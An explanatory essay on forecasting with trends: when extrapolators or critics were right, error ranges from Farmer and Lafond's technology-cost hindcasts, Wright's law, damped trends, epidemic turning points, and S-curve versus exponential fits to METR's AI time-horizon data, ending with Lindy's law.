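| Falling birth rates | UN projections | Assumed levelling off | Mostly extrapolators so far |
| Air speed record | No prominent critic | Limits of each engine type; no buyer for the next | Trend stopped in 1976 |
| US nuclear power | Amory Lovins, 1976 | Building costs; slower growth in demand | Critic |

### Why the score means little

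The extrapolators were right in six of these ten cases. That does not give a trend that critics call absurd a 60 percent chance of continuing, because the cases are not a random sample. People remember them because the outcomes were striking. Astral Codex Ten calls its examples a "Hall Of Fame" of misidentified S-curves, so each one is there because the critics were wrong. Someone could compile an equally long list of failed doomsday predictions.

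Ordinary failures are missing from both lists. In 2000 the chip industry's roadmap projected that memory would fill 94 percent of a chip's area by 2014. Designers found other uses for the transistors, and few people outside the industry have heard of the forecast. Ordinary successes are missing too. If von Foerster and his colleagues had ended their forecast in 2000, at 6.9 billion people, they would have been 12 percent off after forty years, which is quite good, and almost nobody would remember the paper.

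Counting individual predictions creates another bias, because people can wrongly predict a trend's end many times before it happens. If a trend lasts forty years and somebody predicts at the start of each year that it will end within twelve months, thirty-nine of the forty predictions are wrong, even though the trend does end. Hutcheson gives his personal record on Moore's law as "38:0". That is some evidence that any particular year is unlikely to be the last, but very little evidence about whether the trend will last another twenty. The 38 wins are also not independent, since they all came from one long-lived trend, just as the IEA's string of misses came from one assumption.

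How often the critics were right also depends on who is counting and how they define the trend. Hutcheson is an insider who has argued publicly that Moore's law would continue, and counting transistors per chip leaves out clock speeds, which stopped rising.

A usable base rate would have to come from a sample chosen before anyone saw the results. Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, describes how he did this for population. He assembled 1,000 forecasts, compared each with the figure that followed, and found "ample room for improvement". Population suits this method because each forecast is a number that can be checked against a later census. Keyfitz observes that it is hard to say even what a thinker like Marx forecast. Many objections to steep trends have the same defect, since "this is absurd" includes neither a number nor a date.

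### How much weight an objection deserves

Even without a base rate, one can ask how much an objection should change the estimated odds that a trend is about to end. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence,

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the objection if the trend is about to end) / (chance of hearing it if the trend will continue)

People call steep trends incredible whether or not they are about to end. They did so in 1961, when population growth was still speeding up. If the objection is equally likely in both cases, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and hearing the objection should not change the odds that the trend is about to end. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers can point to a specific obstacle in 60 percent of the trends that are about to end and in 20 percent of those that will continue. The ratio is then 3, so learning of such an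 obstacle should change even odds to three to one that the trend is about to end.

Critics who named an obstacle could still be wrong, however. Pearl, the people who wrote off optical lithography and those who worried about factory costs and yields all named one, but they usually mistook a limit on the current method for a limit on the trend itself. A wavelength of 436 nanometres limits what a chipmaker can print only until somebody builds a machine that uses shorter wavelengths. Pollack's objection was stronger because the heat problem affected every processor built from the same kind of transistor, and no replacement was ready.

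The air speed record shows how hard it can be to tell in advance whether a limit on one technology will end the whole trend. An engineer who said that propellers could not go much faster was correct, but jets broke the record anyway. An engineer who said the same of the last type of engine correctly predicted the end of the trend, because by then nobody was willing to pay for a successor. A critic who raises this kind of objection therefore has to show that a replacement is impossible or not worth its cost, and should give the level at which the limit takes effect so that others can work out when the trend would reach it.

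Astral Codex Ten argues that critics should either present their own model of what drives the trend or accept Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. That is fair to ask of someone who only says that all exponentials end. But the rule would have failed badly in 1960. Population had followed the hyperbola for nearly two thousand years, so Lindy's law would have predicted about two thousand more, although the curve's own formula could hold for only another 66.

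Unlike a simple exponential, every hyperbolic forecast, whether of population or world output, reaches infinity on a specific date, so it must fail by then. But that date doesn't show how high the quantity will rise first. World population, for example, has grown by about 5 billion since von Foerster's critics called his paper a joke.

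## Putting an error range on an extrapolated trend

Famous extrapolations are a biased sample, so a better test is to apply the same method to many technologies, including ones without well-known forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals. They used whatever records they could find, many of them only 15 or 20 years long, and took most of the chemical series from a book published in 1972. They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

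### A steady trend with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond assumed that every technology follows the same simple process:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, and the shock is a random number that averages zero and has a typical size, or standard deviation, of K. A steady negative μ makes cost fall exponentially, as in Moore's law. Transistors had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, so their cost fell by about 39 percent in an average year, and a typical shock left it 27 percent higher or 21 percent lower than the trend implied.

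Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage raises the cost by 10 percent one year, the cost does not tend to return to its old trend line afterward. The forecast therefore starts from the latest cost, not from a line fitted through the whole record, and adds the average past change for each year ahead. Farmer and Lafond found this more accurate on average than extending a fitted line, especially over short periods.

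A forecast made in this way can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks will occur, and the forecaster may have misjudged the drift because old shocks distorted the record. Suppose that someone forecasts τ years ahead from m years of data:

- Each future shock has a variance (average squared size) of K². The variances of independent shocks add up, so after τ years they come to τK².
- An average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m. The same mistake about the drift then enters the forecast every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance τ² times as large, or τ²K²/m.

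Together these give

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two parts of the error are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from not knowing the true slope.

In 1965 Moore had six years of data and extrapolated ten years ahead. The bracket is 10 + 100/6 = 26.7, and its square root is 5.2, so the typical error is 5.2 times the yearly shock. With a fifty-year record, the bracket would be 10 + 100/50 = 12 and the typical error 3.5 times the shock. Even an endless record would leave a typical error of 3.2 times the shock, because nobody can predict the next ten shocks.

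### Testing the formula on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from the data available at past dates and comparing them with what followed. For each technology they chose a year, used only the five most recent yearly changes to estimate the drift and the size of the shocks, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. Then they moved forward one year and did it again. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. They divided each error by the estimated size of the yearly shocks so that they could compare errors across steady and erratic technologies.

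The squared errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, but were about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks are not independent. A year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to come before another one, so errors build up instead of cancelling out. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond added a fraction θ of the previous year's random disturbance to the current one. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give a simple approximation of the result:

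expected squared error ≈ K² × (1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

A value of θ = 0.63 matched the hindcasts best, which multiplies the squared error by 1.9 and the typical error by about 1.4. The table uses the exact version of the correction, which gives slightly smaller errors. The last column converts these errors into factors for a technology with a yearly shock of 0.24, the same as the transistor's.

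| Years of data | Years ahead | Typical error in yearly shocks, if independent | If correlated | Correlated error as a factor, for K = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 20 | 9.3 | 12.3 | 19 |
| 50 | 5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.6 |

On these figures, someone in Moore's position should have expected about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 5.1 of the truth. For a 95 percent chance, the error in logarithms is about twice as large, so the factor is squared, giving 26. Moore's forecast was off by a factor of two, well inside both ranges. The comparison is approximate because the shock of 0.24 comes from 38 years of transistor costs, whereas Moore was forecasting component counts. He also had too little data to estimate the shock reliably. With six years of data, that uncertainty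 raises the typical error by another 29 percent, compared with 2 percent for a fifty-year record.

Moore was predicting growth of about a thousandfold, at one doubling a year. At that rate, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of five is only 2.3 years early or late. When a trend is steep, forecasts are often poor at predicting the level on a given date but fairly good at predicting when a given level will be reached.

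This seems to hold for slower technologies too. Farmer and Lafond found that those with faster improvement also had larger shocks, roughly in proportion:

yearly shock = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement

where both are in logarithms. A technology that improves by 0.10 a year would have a shock of about 0.10, and one that improves by 0.50 a shock of 0.40. In both cases the shock is a little less than one year's progress, so a ten-year forecast from fifty years of data would typically be about four years early or late. If the relationship is real, a steep trend is no harder to date than a gentle one, and steepness by itself is a poor reason to reject an extrapolation. But Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this pattern, and its steep end depends on five technologies: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

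### How far to trust the test

Farmer and Lafond chose θ to make the formula match the size of the hindcast errors, so that agreement is limited evidence for the formula. Averaging the values of θ for individual technologies gave only about 0.25, which their statistical tests rejected as too low. The shape of the error curve is better evidence, because one value of θ reproduced the growth of errors over 20 forecast lengths, and the shape stayed the same when they randomly removed half of the technologies.

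When they lengthened the record, m, from 4 to 16 years, errors fell about as much as the formula predicted. Old data were therefore still useful, which would not be true if drifts changed often. Extrapolating only the latest and steepest part of a chart may be right if the trend has changed, but a shorter record increases the error, and the forecaster needs evidence for the change besides the steeper slope.

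Over longer periods, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Fewer technologies had records long enough to test the longer forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 years of data they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a yearly shock of 0.15. Those values give a middle forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, and a two-thirds chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent. Nobody can know that the trend won't reverse, but experience with other technologies gives a rough probability that it will.

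### Time or production

Moore's law, in its general form, makes progress depend only on time. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for aircraft, now known as Wright's law. Cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

where B and w are constants. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things.

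*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such rules by hindcasting on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between rules. A rule based only on annual production, which therefore reflects the savings from making more at once, did worse over short periods.

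They dropped one rule, which combined Moore's law with Wright's, because it fit past costs well but forecast badly. Such a formula has enough adjustable numbers to fit the random variation in the record as well as the trend. Hanson's gradual model of economic growth had a similar problem.

Wright's and Moore's laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. When it does, each year adds the same number of doublings, and the two laws give the same forecast. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. In Lafond and colleagues' figures for solar panels, the Wright's law exponent w is 0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23 percent. Cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year in logarithms, doubling every 2.2 years. Multiplying 0.38 by 0.318 gives 0.121, which equals the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost that they measured directly.

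If the growth of solar production halved, Moore's law would still predict that costs fall by 11 percent a year, whereas Wright's law would predict 6 percent. Nagy and colleagues could not test which is right, because their data included too few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since lower prices are a cause of higher sales as well as a result.

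Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws again on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. For a forecast that assumes business as usual, extrapolating over time works about as well as extrapolating from production and is easier. But extrapolating over time can't show what would happen if investment rose or fell sharply.

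Wright's law also requires a decision about whose production to count. A factory may learn from every factory in the world or only from those using the same design. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that, for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, different reasonable choices lead to materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate. An error range based on only one choice is therefore too narrow.

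### Trend models against experts

Energy technologies allow a direct comparison of expert and model forecasts, because researchers have both cost records and surveys in which experts gave ranges for future costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* used Moore's and Wright's laws to forecast the costs of six technologies from various past dates, then compared these forecasts and the experts' with actual costs in 2019. Overall, the models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle forecasts were closer to it.

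Experts' ranges were usually narrower than the models' ranges, which helps explain why they missed the actual outcome more often. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts also found many experts inaccurate and often seriously overconfident.

Both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies, whereas Farmer and Lafond found slight optimism. The comparison suggests that widespread policies, along with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the misses had a common cause, but they still show that progress can accelerate beyond its past trend. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, wind power costs also fell far more in five years than experts had predicted in 2015, and experts in 2020 expected costs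 in 2050 to be half what experts had forecast in the earlier survey.

When there is no long record to extrapolate, experts can still help by describing the technology, which they seem to do better than predicting its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised, and researchers then use learning rates from similar technologies. When its developers checked the method against past costs of wind and two kinds of solar power, 83 to 100 percent of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs.

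Short tests of extrapolation are easy to pass. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes one in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014 and found that all the transistor counts from the next four years fell within the predicted range. By the formula above, if yearly shocks are independent, a four-year forecast from 44 years of data should have a typical error of 2.1 times a typical yearly shock. Passing such a test supports other four-year forecasts but is little evidence that a twenty-year forecast will be accurate.

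### Why business forecasters flatten their trends

General forecasting research supports more caution. Much of it comes from competitions in which researchers run many methods on the same historical series and score the forecasts against withheld later values. Spyros Makridakis organised the first large one, which used 1,001 series, mostly of company sales, industry sales and economic statistics. Methods that extended a straight line often overshot at long range.

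Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested a damped trend on the same data. It shrinks the growth that the forecaster adds for each further period:

forecast h periods ahead = current level + (φ + φ² + ... + φ^h) × current trend

The forecast is a straight line if φ = 1, but if φ is below 1, each step is smaller than the last and the forecast levels off. At φ = 0.9, total future growth cannot exceed nine periods' worth of the current trend. The computer estimates φ from the data, usually close to 1 for a strong, steady trend and lower for an erratic one.

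The damped trend's average error was 8.3 percent one period ahead, against 8.7 percent for the straight line. Eighteen periods ahead, the average errors were 21.7 and 24.8 percent. Gardner (2015) reports in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* that, in a later test, the fitting procedure produced some damping for 84 percent of 3,003 series from another competition. He calls the damped trend the most accurate extrapolation method on average, but he helped invent it, and a different method did better in that competition.

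The model's advantage depended on the kind of series. In a smaller sample of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had strong trends. The model damped only about a fifth of them, and its average accuracy was about the same as the straight line's. It was more accurate than the line on the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were much more erratic. A competing system that damped every series made some extremely large errors, because its forecasts fell far below the series that kept growing.

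Moore's 1965 trend shows that automatic damping can produce large underestimates. Suppose a forecaster had started from 64 components and one doubling a year, and had damped the doublings with φ = 0.9. The forecast for 1975 would have been about 3,700 components, nearly nine times too low, and the forecast would eventually have levelled off at 33,000, roughly the number that chips had already reached in 1975. Fitting φ to Moore's nearly straight line would probably have given a value close to 1 and avoided this mistake.

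Gardner cites *Megamistakes* (1989), in which Steven Schnaars reviewed thirty years of published forecasts about new technologies, products and markets. Most of the errors were overestimates, and the largest came from forecasts of accelerating growth. This is another reason for caution, though it applies more directly to hyperbolic forecasts of population or world output than to a steady exponential.

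Predicting that a new product will succeed is also different from extending a measured trend, because a forecaster who correctly predicts that a component will keep getting cheaper can still be wrong about whether people will buy what it makes possible. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record of forecasting breakthrough technologies, and suggests watching instead for rapid, sustained improvement in components such as computer chips.

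If a technology's performance record is long and smooth, the hindcasts by Farmer and Lafond are the more relevant guide, and they support little damping over about ten years. The competitions support a flatter forecast when the record is short or erratic.

### What the range leaves out

The technology data are biased in favour of extrapolation. Nobody keeps a long cost record for a product that failed early, so the databases consist mostly of survivors. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data came from published studies of falling costs and are not a representative sample.

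Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies without significant improvement, among them crude oil, petrol and nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They judged improvement from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then rose for ten might therefore have dropped out of the sample, even though extrapolation fails in such cases.

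Most of the records measure cost, which is only one kind of progress. The data are not adjusted for quality, although a television from one decade is a different product from a television of the next. Farmer and Lafond expect that better measures would make forecasts more accurate. These tests do not show whether the same errors apply to measures of performance, such as clock speed or the length of task a machine can complete.

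The formula's most serious limit is that it assumes a constant drift. The historical data include some breaks in trend, which increased the errors Farmer and Lafond measured. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. But we can learn little about a trend that stops completely by averaging over many technologies.

Suppose a technology has improved by 0.50 a year for thirty years, with yearly shocks of 0.24, and then stops improving. Ten years later, the forecast is wrong by a factor of about 150. In logarithms, that error is more than four times the typical one, even with the correction for correlated shocks, and under the model its probability is less than one in a thousand. Something close to this happened to processor clock speeds after 2004.

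A forecaster can allow for such a break by estimating its probability separately. For example, if a trend had a 3 percent chance each year of stopping for good, it would have a 26 percent chance of stopping within ten years, and the formula's range would describe only the other 74 percent of cases. The formula cannot supply the real yearly probability, which depends on whether growth is already slowing and on what has been driving it.

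## Telling a continuing exponential from one about to flatten

The data on a growing quantity contain very little information about its ceiling until late in its growth. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity S approaches its ceiling K:

growth rate = r × (1 − S/K)

where r is the growth rate at the start. The ceiling affects growth only through the fraction S/K. While S is small, that fraction is close to zero whether K is a thousand or a million.

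The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially double every year. Two of them have ceilings, and one ceiling is ten times as high as the other.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 | 4,096 |
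| 15 | 970 | 7,662 | 32,768 |

The columns agree within 2 percent through year 4. In year 6 the lowest is 6 percent below the highest, but a forecaster would have trouble noticing that gap, because they also have to estimate the starting growth rate from the data. For example, an exponential with no ceiling that doubles every 12.2 months stays within 3 percent of the lowest curve for all six years. By year 15 the two S-curves differ by a factor of eight.

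The date of the flattening is less sensitive to the ceiling. Raising the ceiling tenfold moves the inflection point from year 10 to year 13.3, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. If the quantity doubles every four months, the delay is only 13 months, so a forecaster could misjudge the ceiling by a factor of ten and still be only about a year off on the date.

The formula also shows how much warning to expect. At a quarter of the ceiling, the doubling time is a third longer than at the start, and at half the ceiling, the inflection point, it is twice as long. If the initial doubling time is four months, going from a quarter to half takes about six months. Only a few leading AI models appear in that time, and each measurement is imprecise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), for example, puts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. It also reports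 that revising the task suite changed the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. That difference is as large as the slowdown on a logistic curve between the start and a point almost a fifth of the way to the ceiling.

### What epidemics show about turning points

Epidemics are an easier case, because everyone knows that infections have a limit and new data arrive every day. Even so, forecasters usually recognise the turning point only after it has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-curves to the 2003 outbreak of the lung disease SARS in Toronto and found that its three turning points could be detected only 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred.

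The last of these was on 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the fitted curve gave an eventual total of 223 cases for that phase, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271. By 31 May it had dropped to 253, close to the final estimate of 249, which the first range was slightly too narrow to include. The estimated ceiling therefore changed by about 20 percent after growth had begun to slow.

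The same outbreak shows that flattening can be temporary. Infections levelled off in March, then rose again within weeks in a second wave.

Outside knowledge can make up for some of the missing data. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* studied the 2015–2016 Zika epidemic in Brazil and found that estimates of its final size settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes, which spread Zika, become scarce from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before then. As the assumed date of the turning point got closer to the true one, the estimated final size approached the figure that the full data later gave.

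In a discussion of the slogan *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, one participant defends the exponential as a simple model that works locally. Another replies that an S-curve also works locally, is hardly more complicated, and doesn't go wrong at some unspecified later date. Both are right about short forecasts, where the two curves give nearly the same answer. For longer forecasts, the S-curve is better only if the forecaster has some evidence for the ceiling. Without evidence, the ceiling is a guess that can look more precise than it is because a computer calculated it.

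### The S-curve fitted to AI time horizons

In early 2026, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani at Wharton, argued that AI had already passed its inflection point. The paper fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons up to November 2025 and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025. METR had also tried S-curves, but with inflection points far in the future.

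The inflection date implies a ceiling on the time horizon. On METR's original task suite, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 (July 2025) had one of 109, so a curve running close to both would have been at about 103 minutes on 6 June. If the curve was an ordinary logistic, its ceiling would be twice its value at the inflection point, or about 206 minutes, and no AI model would ever complete half of the tasks that take a person three and a half hours.

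The data available in mid-November 2025 seemed to show a slowdown. The horizon had doubled in under four months between o1 and o3. It then rose from 94 minutes for o3 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months later, a doubling time of about eight months. But Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite. That one result cut the doubling time since o3 to four and a half months.

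Some of the slowdown also comes from the choice of tasks. Between o3 and GPT-5 (August 2025), the doubling time was nearly seven months on the original suite but four and a half on the revised one, because METR's revised figure for GPT-5 was 55 percent higher.

The next table compares two simple curves with the original measurements. The S-curve has the ceiling and inflection point just described and passes through the measurement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The exponential doubles every 207 days, METR's first published estimate, and passes through the 56 minutes measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Both are reconstructions that only approximate the curves Ge and colleagues compared.

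| Model | Measured horizon (minutes) | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 0.06 | 5.1 |
| o3, April 2025 | 94 | 77 | 66 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 109 | 120 | 88 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 | 134 | 97 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 173 | 173 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 | 174 | 140 |

Ge and colleagues reported an average squared error of 27 for their model, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If they measured horizons in minutes, which seems likely given the size of these numbers, the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

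This comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in units of time instead of logarithms. In the table, the S-curve's 4-second horizon for GPT-4 is too short by a factor of 90, but that is an error of only about 5 minutes. The exponential is within 6 percent for GPT-4 but misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 36 minutes. An error measured in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally at any length.

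The exponential was also too low for all four models from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In this reconstruction, the S-curve fits 2025 better because its steep middle section matches that year's progress, which was faster than METR's long-run trend, so the better fit is poor evidence that progress was about to stop.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that their models had more adjustable parameters than METR's. They called the comparison of errors unfair because the two methods were designed to minimise different things. They said their goal was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they asked for better ways of testing AI forecasts. Still, a claim that the inflection point has passed can be tested against the next few AI models.

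### What METR measured afterwards

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 40 percent above the implied ceiling. That result alone was not decisive, because its range on the original suite ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR also later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20 percent cut would put Claude Opus 4.5 at 231 minutes, only slightly above the ceiling.

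Later results leave less doubt that the ceiling was too low. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at about 12 hours and that of an early version of Claude Mythos, in April, at 16 hours or more. It measured both on the revised suite, which gave some models longer horizons, so the ceiling has to be raised for a fair comparison. The largest increase METR reported for any model was 55 percent, for GPT-5, and raising the ceiling by that much would put it at about 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice that, and Claude Mythos's is at least three times.

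METR's original exponential was off by about as much. Extended to February 2026, its 207-day doubling time gives three hours, or four and a half with the same 55 percent adjustment. The steeper trend since 2024 gave the most accurate forecast. METR published that trend's 89-day doubling time a week before Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, it gives 9.4 hours, a little below the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6. A short record normally makes a forecast less reliable, as Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs, but here the longer record mixed two growth rates.

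### Two abilities that multiply

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It splits AI capability into base ability, which comes from the model's general training, and reasoning ability, which comes from later training on problems that need several steps. Each follows its own S-curve, and total capability is the product of the two, so their yearly growth factors multiply too. If base ability grows by 40 percent a year and reasoning ability by 100 percent, total capability grows by 180 percent (1.4 × 2 = 2.8). Once base ability levels off, total growth falls to 100 percent a year, and once reasoning ability also levels off, total capability stops growing.

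They proved a more general result for any number of abilities that level off one after another at equal intervals. All of them contribute to growth at first, but each stops contributing when it reaches its ceiling, so total growth slows step by step and then ends. The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on a fixed list of abilities. If researchers keep finding new abilities to improve, as aircraft designers did when jets replaced propellers, the product can keep growing even though each ability flattens.

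Ge and colleagues noted that their list is short. It omits both earlier sources of progress, such as larger models and more training data, and any improvements companies have not made public. They also wrote that the assumption that abilities multiply still needs substantial testing.

The two-part model gave nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levelled off only after that. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos came earlier. They suggest that both forecasts were too low, but they don't test whether progress is about to level off as the two-part model predicts. That levelling-off could still happen, even though the paper's simple S-curve failed.

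### Several curves, one set of data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the statistician Jonas Moss (2026) fitted METR's results with four different curves for how AI ability changes over time. He used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty, with AI models as the test-takers and METR's tasks as the questions. He then compared how well each curve predicted results withheld from the fit. All four predicted them nearly equally well but gave different forecasts.

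| Shape of the trend | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Superexponential, quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law, free to bend either way | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
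| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The dates in brackets are 95 percent ranges that assume the curve's shape is right. Moss thinks they are too narrow because he treated the human time for each task as exact. Among the three curves that keep rising, the average dates for a one-month horizon differ by only ten months. The S-curve fits the past equally well but differs much more from those three, because it rarely reaches a one-month horizon.

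When Moss let the power law bend either way, it bent upward, so he found no support for slower-than-exponential growth with that formula. But an S-curve, which slows down, fitted about as well. A power law bends gradually over the whole record, while an S-curve can follow a steep line and flatten only at the end, so testing one gives little evidence about the other. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data did not change his initial assumption about that date.

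A METR researcher replied that Moss had left out the models from before 2023, and guessed that a straight or slightly accelerating line would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the curves still fitted about equally well, but all of them fitted poorly around a visible bend in the record. In a later reply to Moss, Korenblit fitted two straight lines joined at a break. The break fell in early 2024, and the second line was more than seven times as steep as the first. Weighting the two fits by how well they predict gave the broken line 64 percent and the single straight line 36 percent, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

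Some of the bend may come from METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model that can do the shortest of them can therefore do many of the longest, and a fairly small gain in ability can raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. The leading models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, which would make the trend look steeper in the middle of the record.

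This can't explain all of the fast growth, because the horizon was already above 30 minutes in February 2025 and still rose about twelvefold over the next year. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the result almost exactly matched METR's chart.

Their finding makes any future flattening harder to interpret. They see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than METR's current ones, which go up to about 30 hours. If tasks of 50 hours are far harder for AI than tasks of 25, the horizon would stall between those lengths even if ability kept improving at its old pace, and the chart would show an S-curve. If difficulty hardly rose over that stretch, the chart would show a sudden acceleration. Before calling either one a change in AI progress,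 a forecaster should check whether ability estimates that don't use human time also changed.

### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander replied to the Wharton curve in his essay on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand its causes, and he offers Lindy's law for cases in which nobody does. The rule assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the lifetime of the trend. If a trend has lasted T years,

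chance that it ends within the next t years = t / (T + t)

If a trend that has lasted T years ends t years from now, the fraction of its lifetime that has already passed is T/(T + t). If it ends sooner, that fraction is larger. Since every fraction is equally likely, the chance that the trend ends within t years is 1 − T/(T + t), which equals t/(T + t). This chance is one half when t = T, so the median forecast is that the trend will last as long again as it already has.

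Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes T seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22 percent. He says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. Under this formula, the average is infinite because a small share of trends last extremely long.

The result depends heavily on the start date. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index began to rise faster in April 2024, close to Korenblit's break. T is 2.6 years when measured from then to late 2026.

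| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 | 18% | 36% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| Acceleration of April 2024 | 2.6 | 43% | 66% |
| The reasoning model o1-preview, September 2024 | 2.2 | 48% | 69% |

Someone who treats AI as the latest part of the growth in computing power since the 1940s would get about 2 percent for the next two years.

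These probabilities refer to different events. If the doubling time went back from four months to seven, the trend since April 2024 would be over, but progress would still be close to its long-run pace since 2019. A trend can also end because progress speeds up, as it did in 2024. The 43 percent is therefore the chance that the recent rate changes in either direction, and the chance that AI stops improving is lower.

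Lindy's law also gives different forecasts depending on whether one counts years or doublings. The horizon doubled about 15 times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and Claude Mythos, at 16 hours, so the median forecast is that the trend lasts another 15 doublings. At four months each, those would take five years, compared with seven in Alexander's version. The chance that the trend ends within two years, or six doublings, is 6/21 (29 percent).

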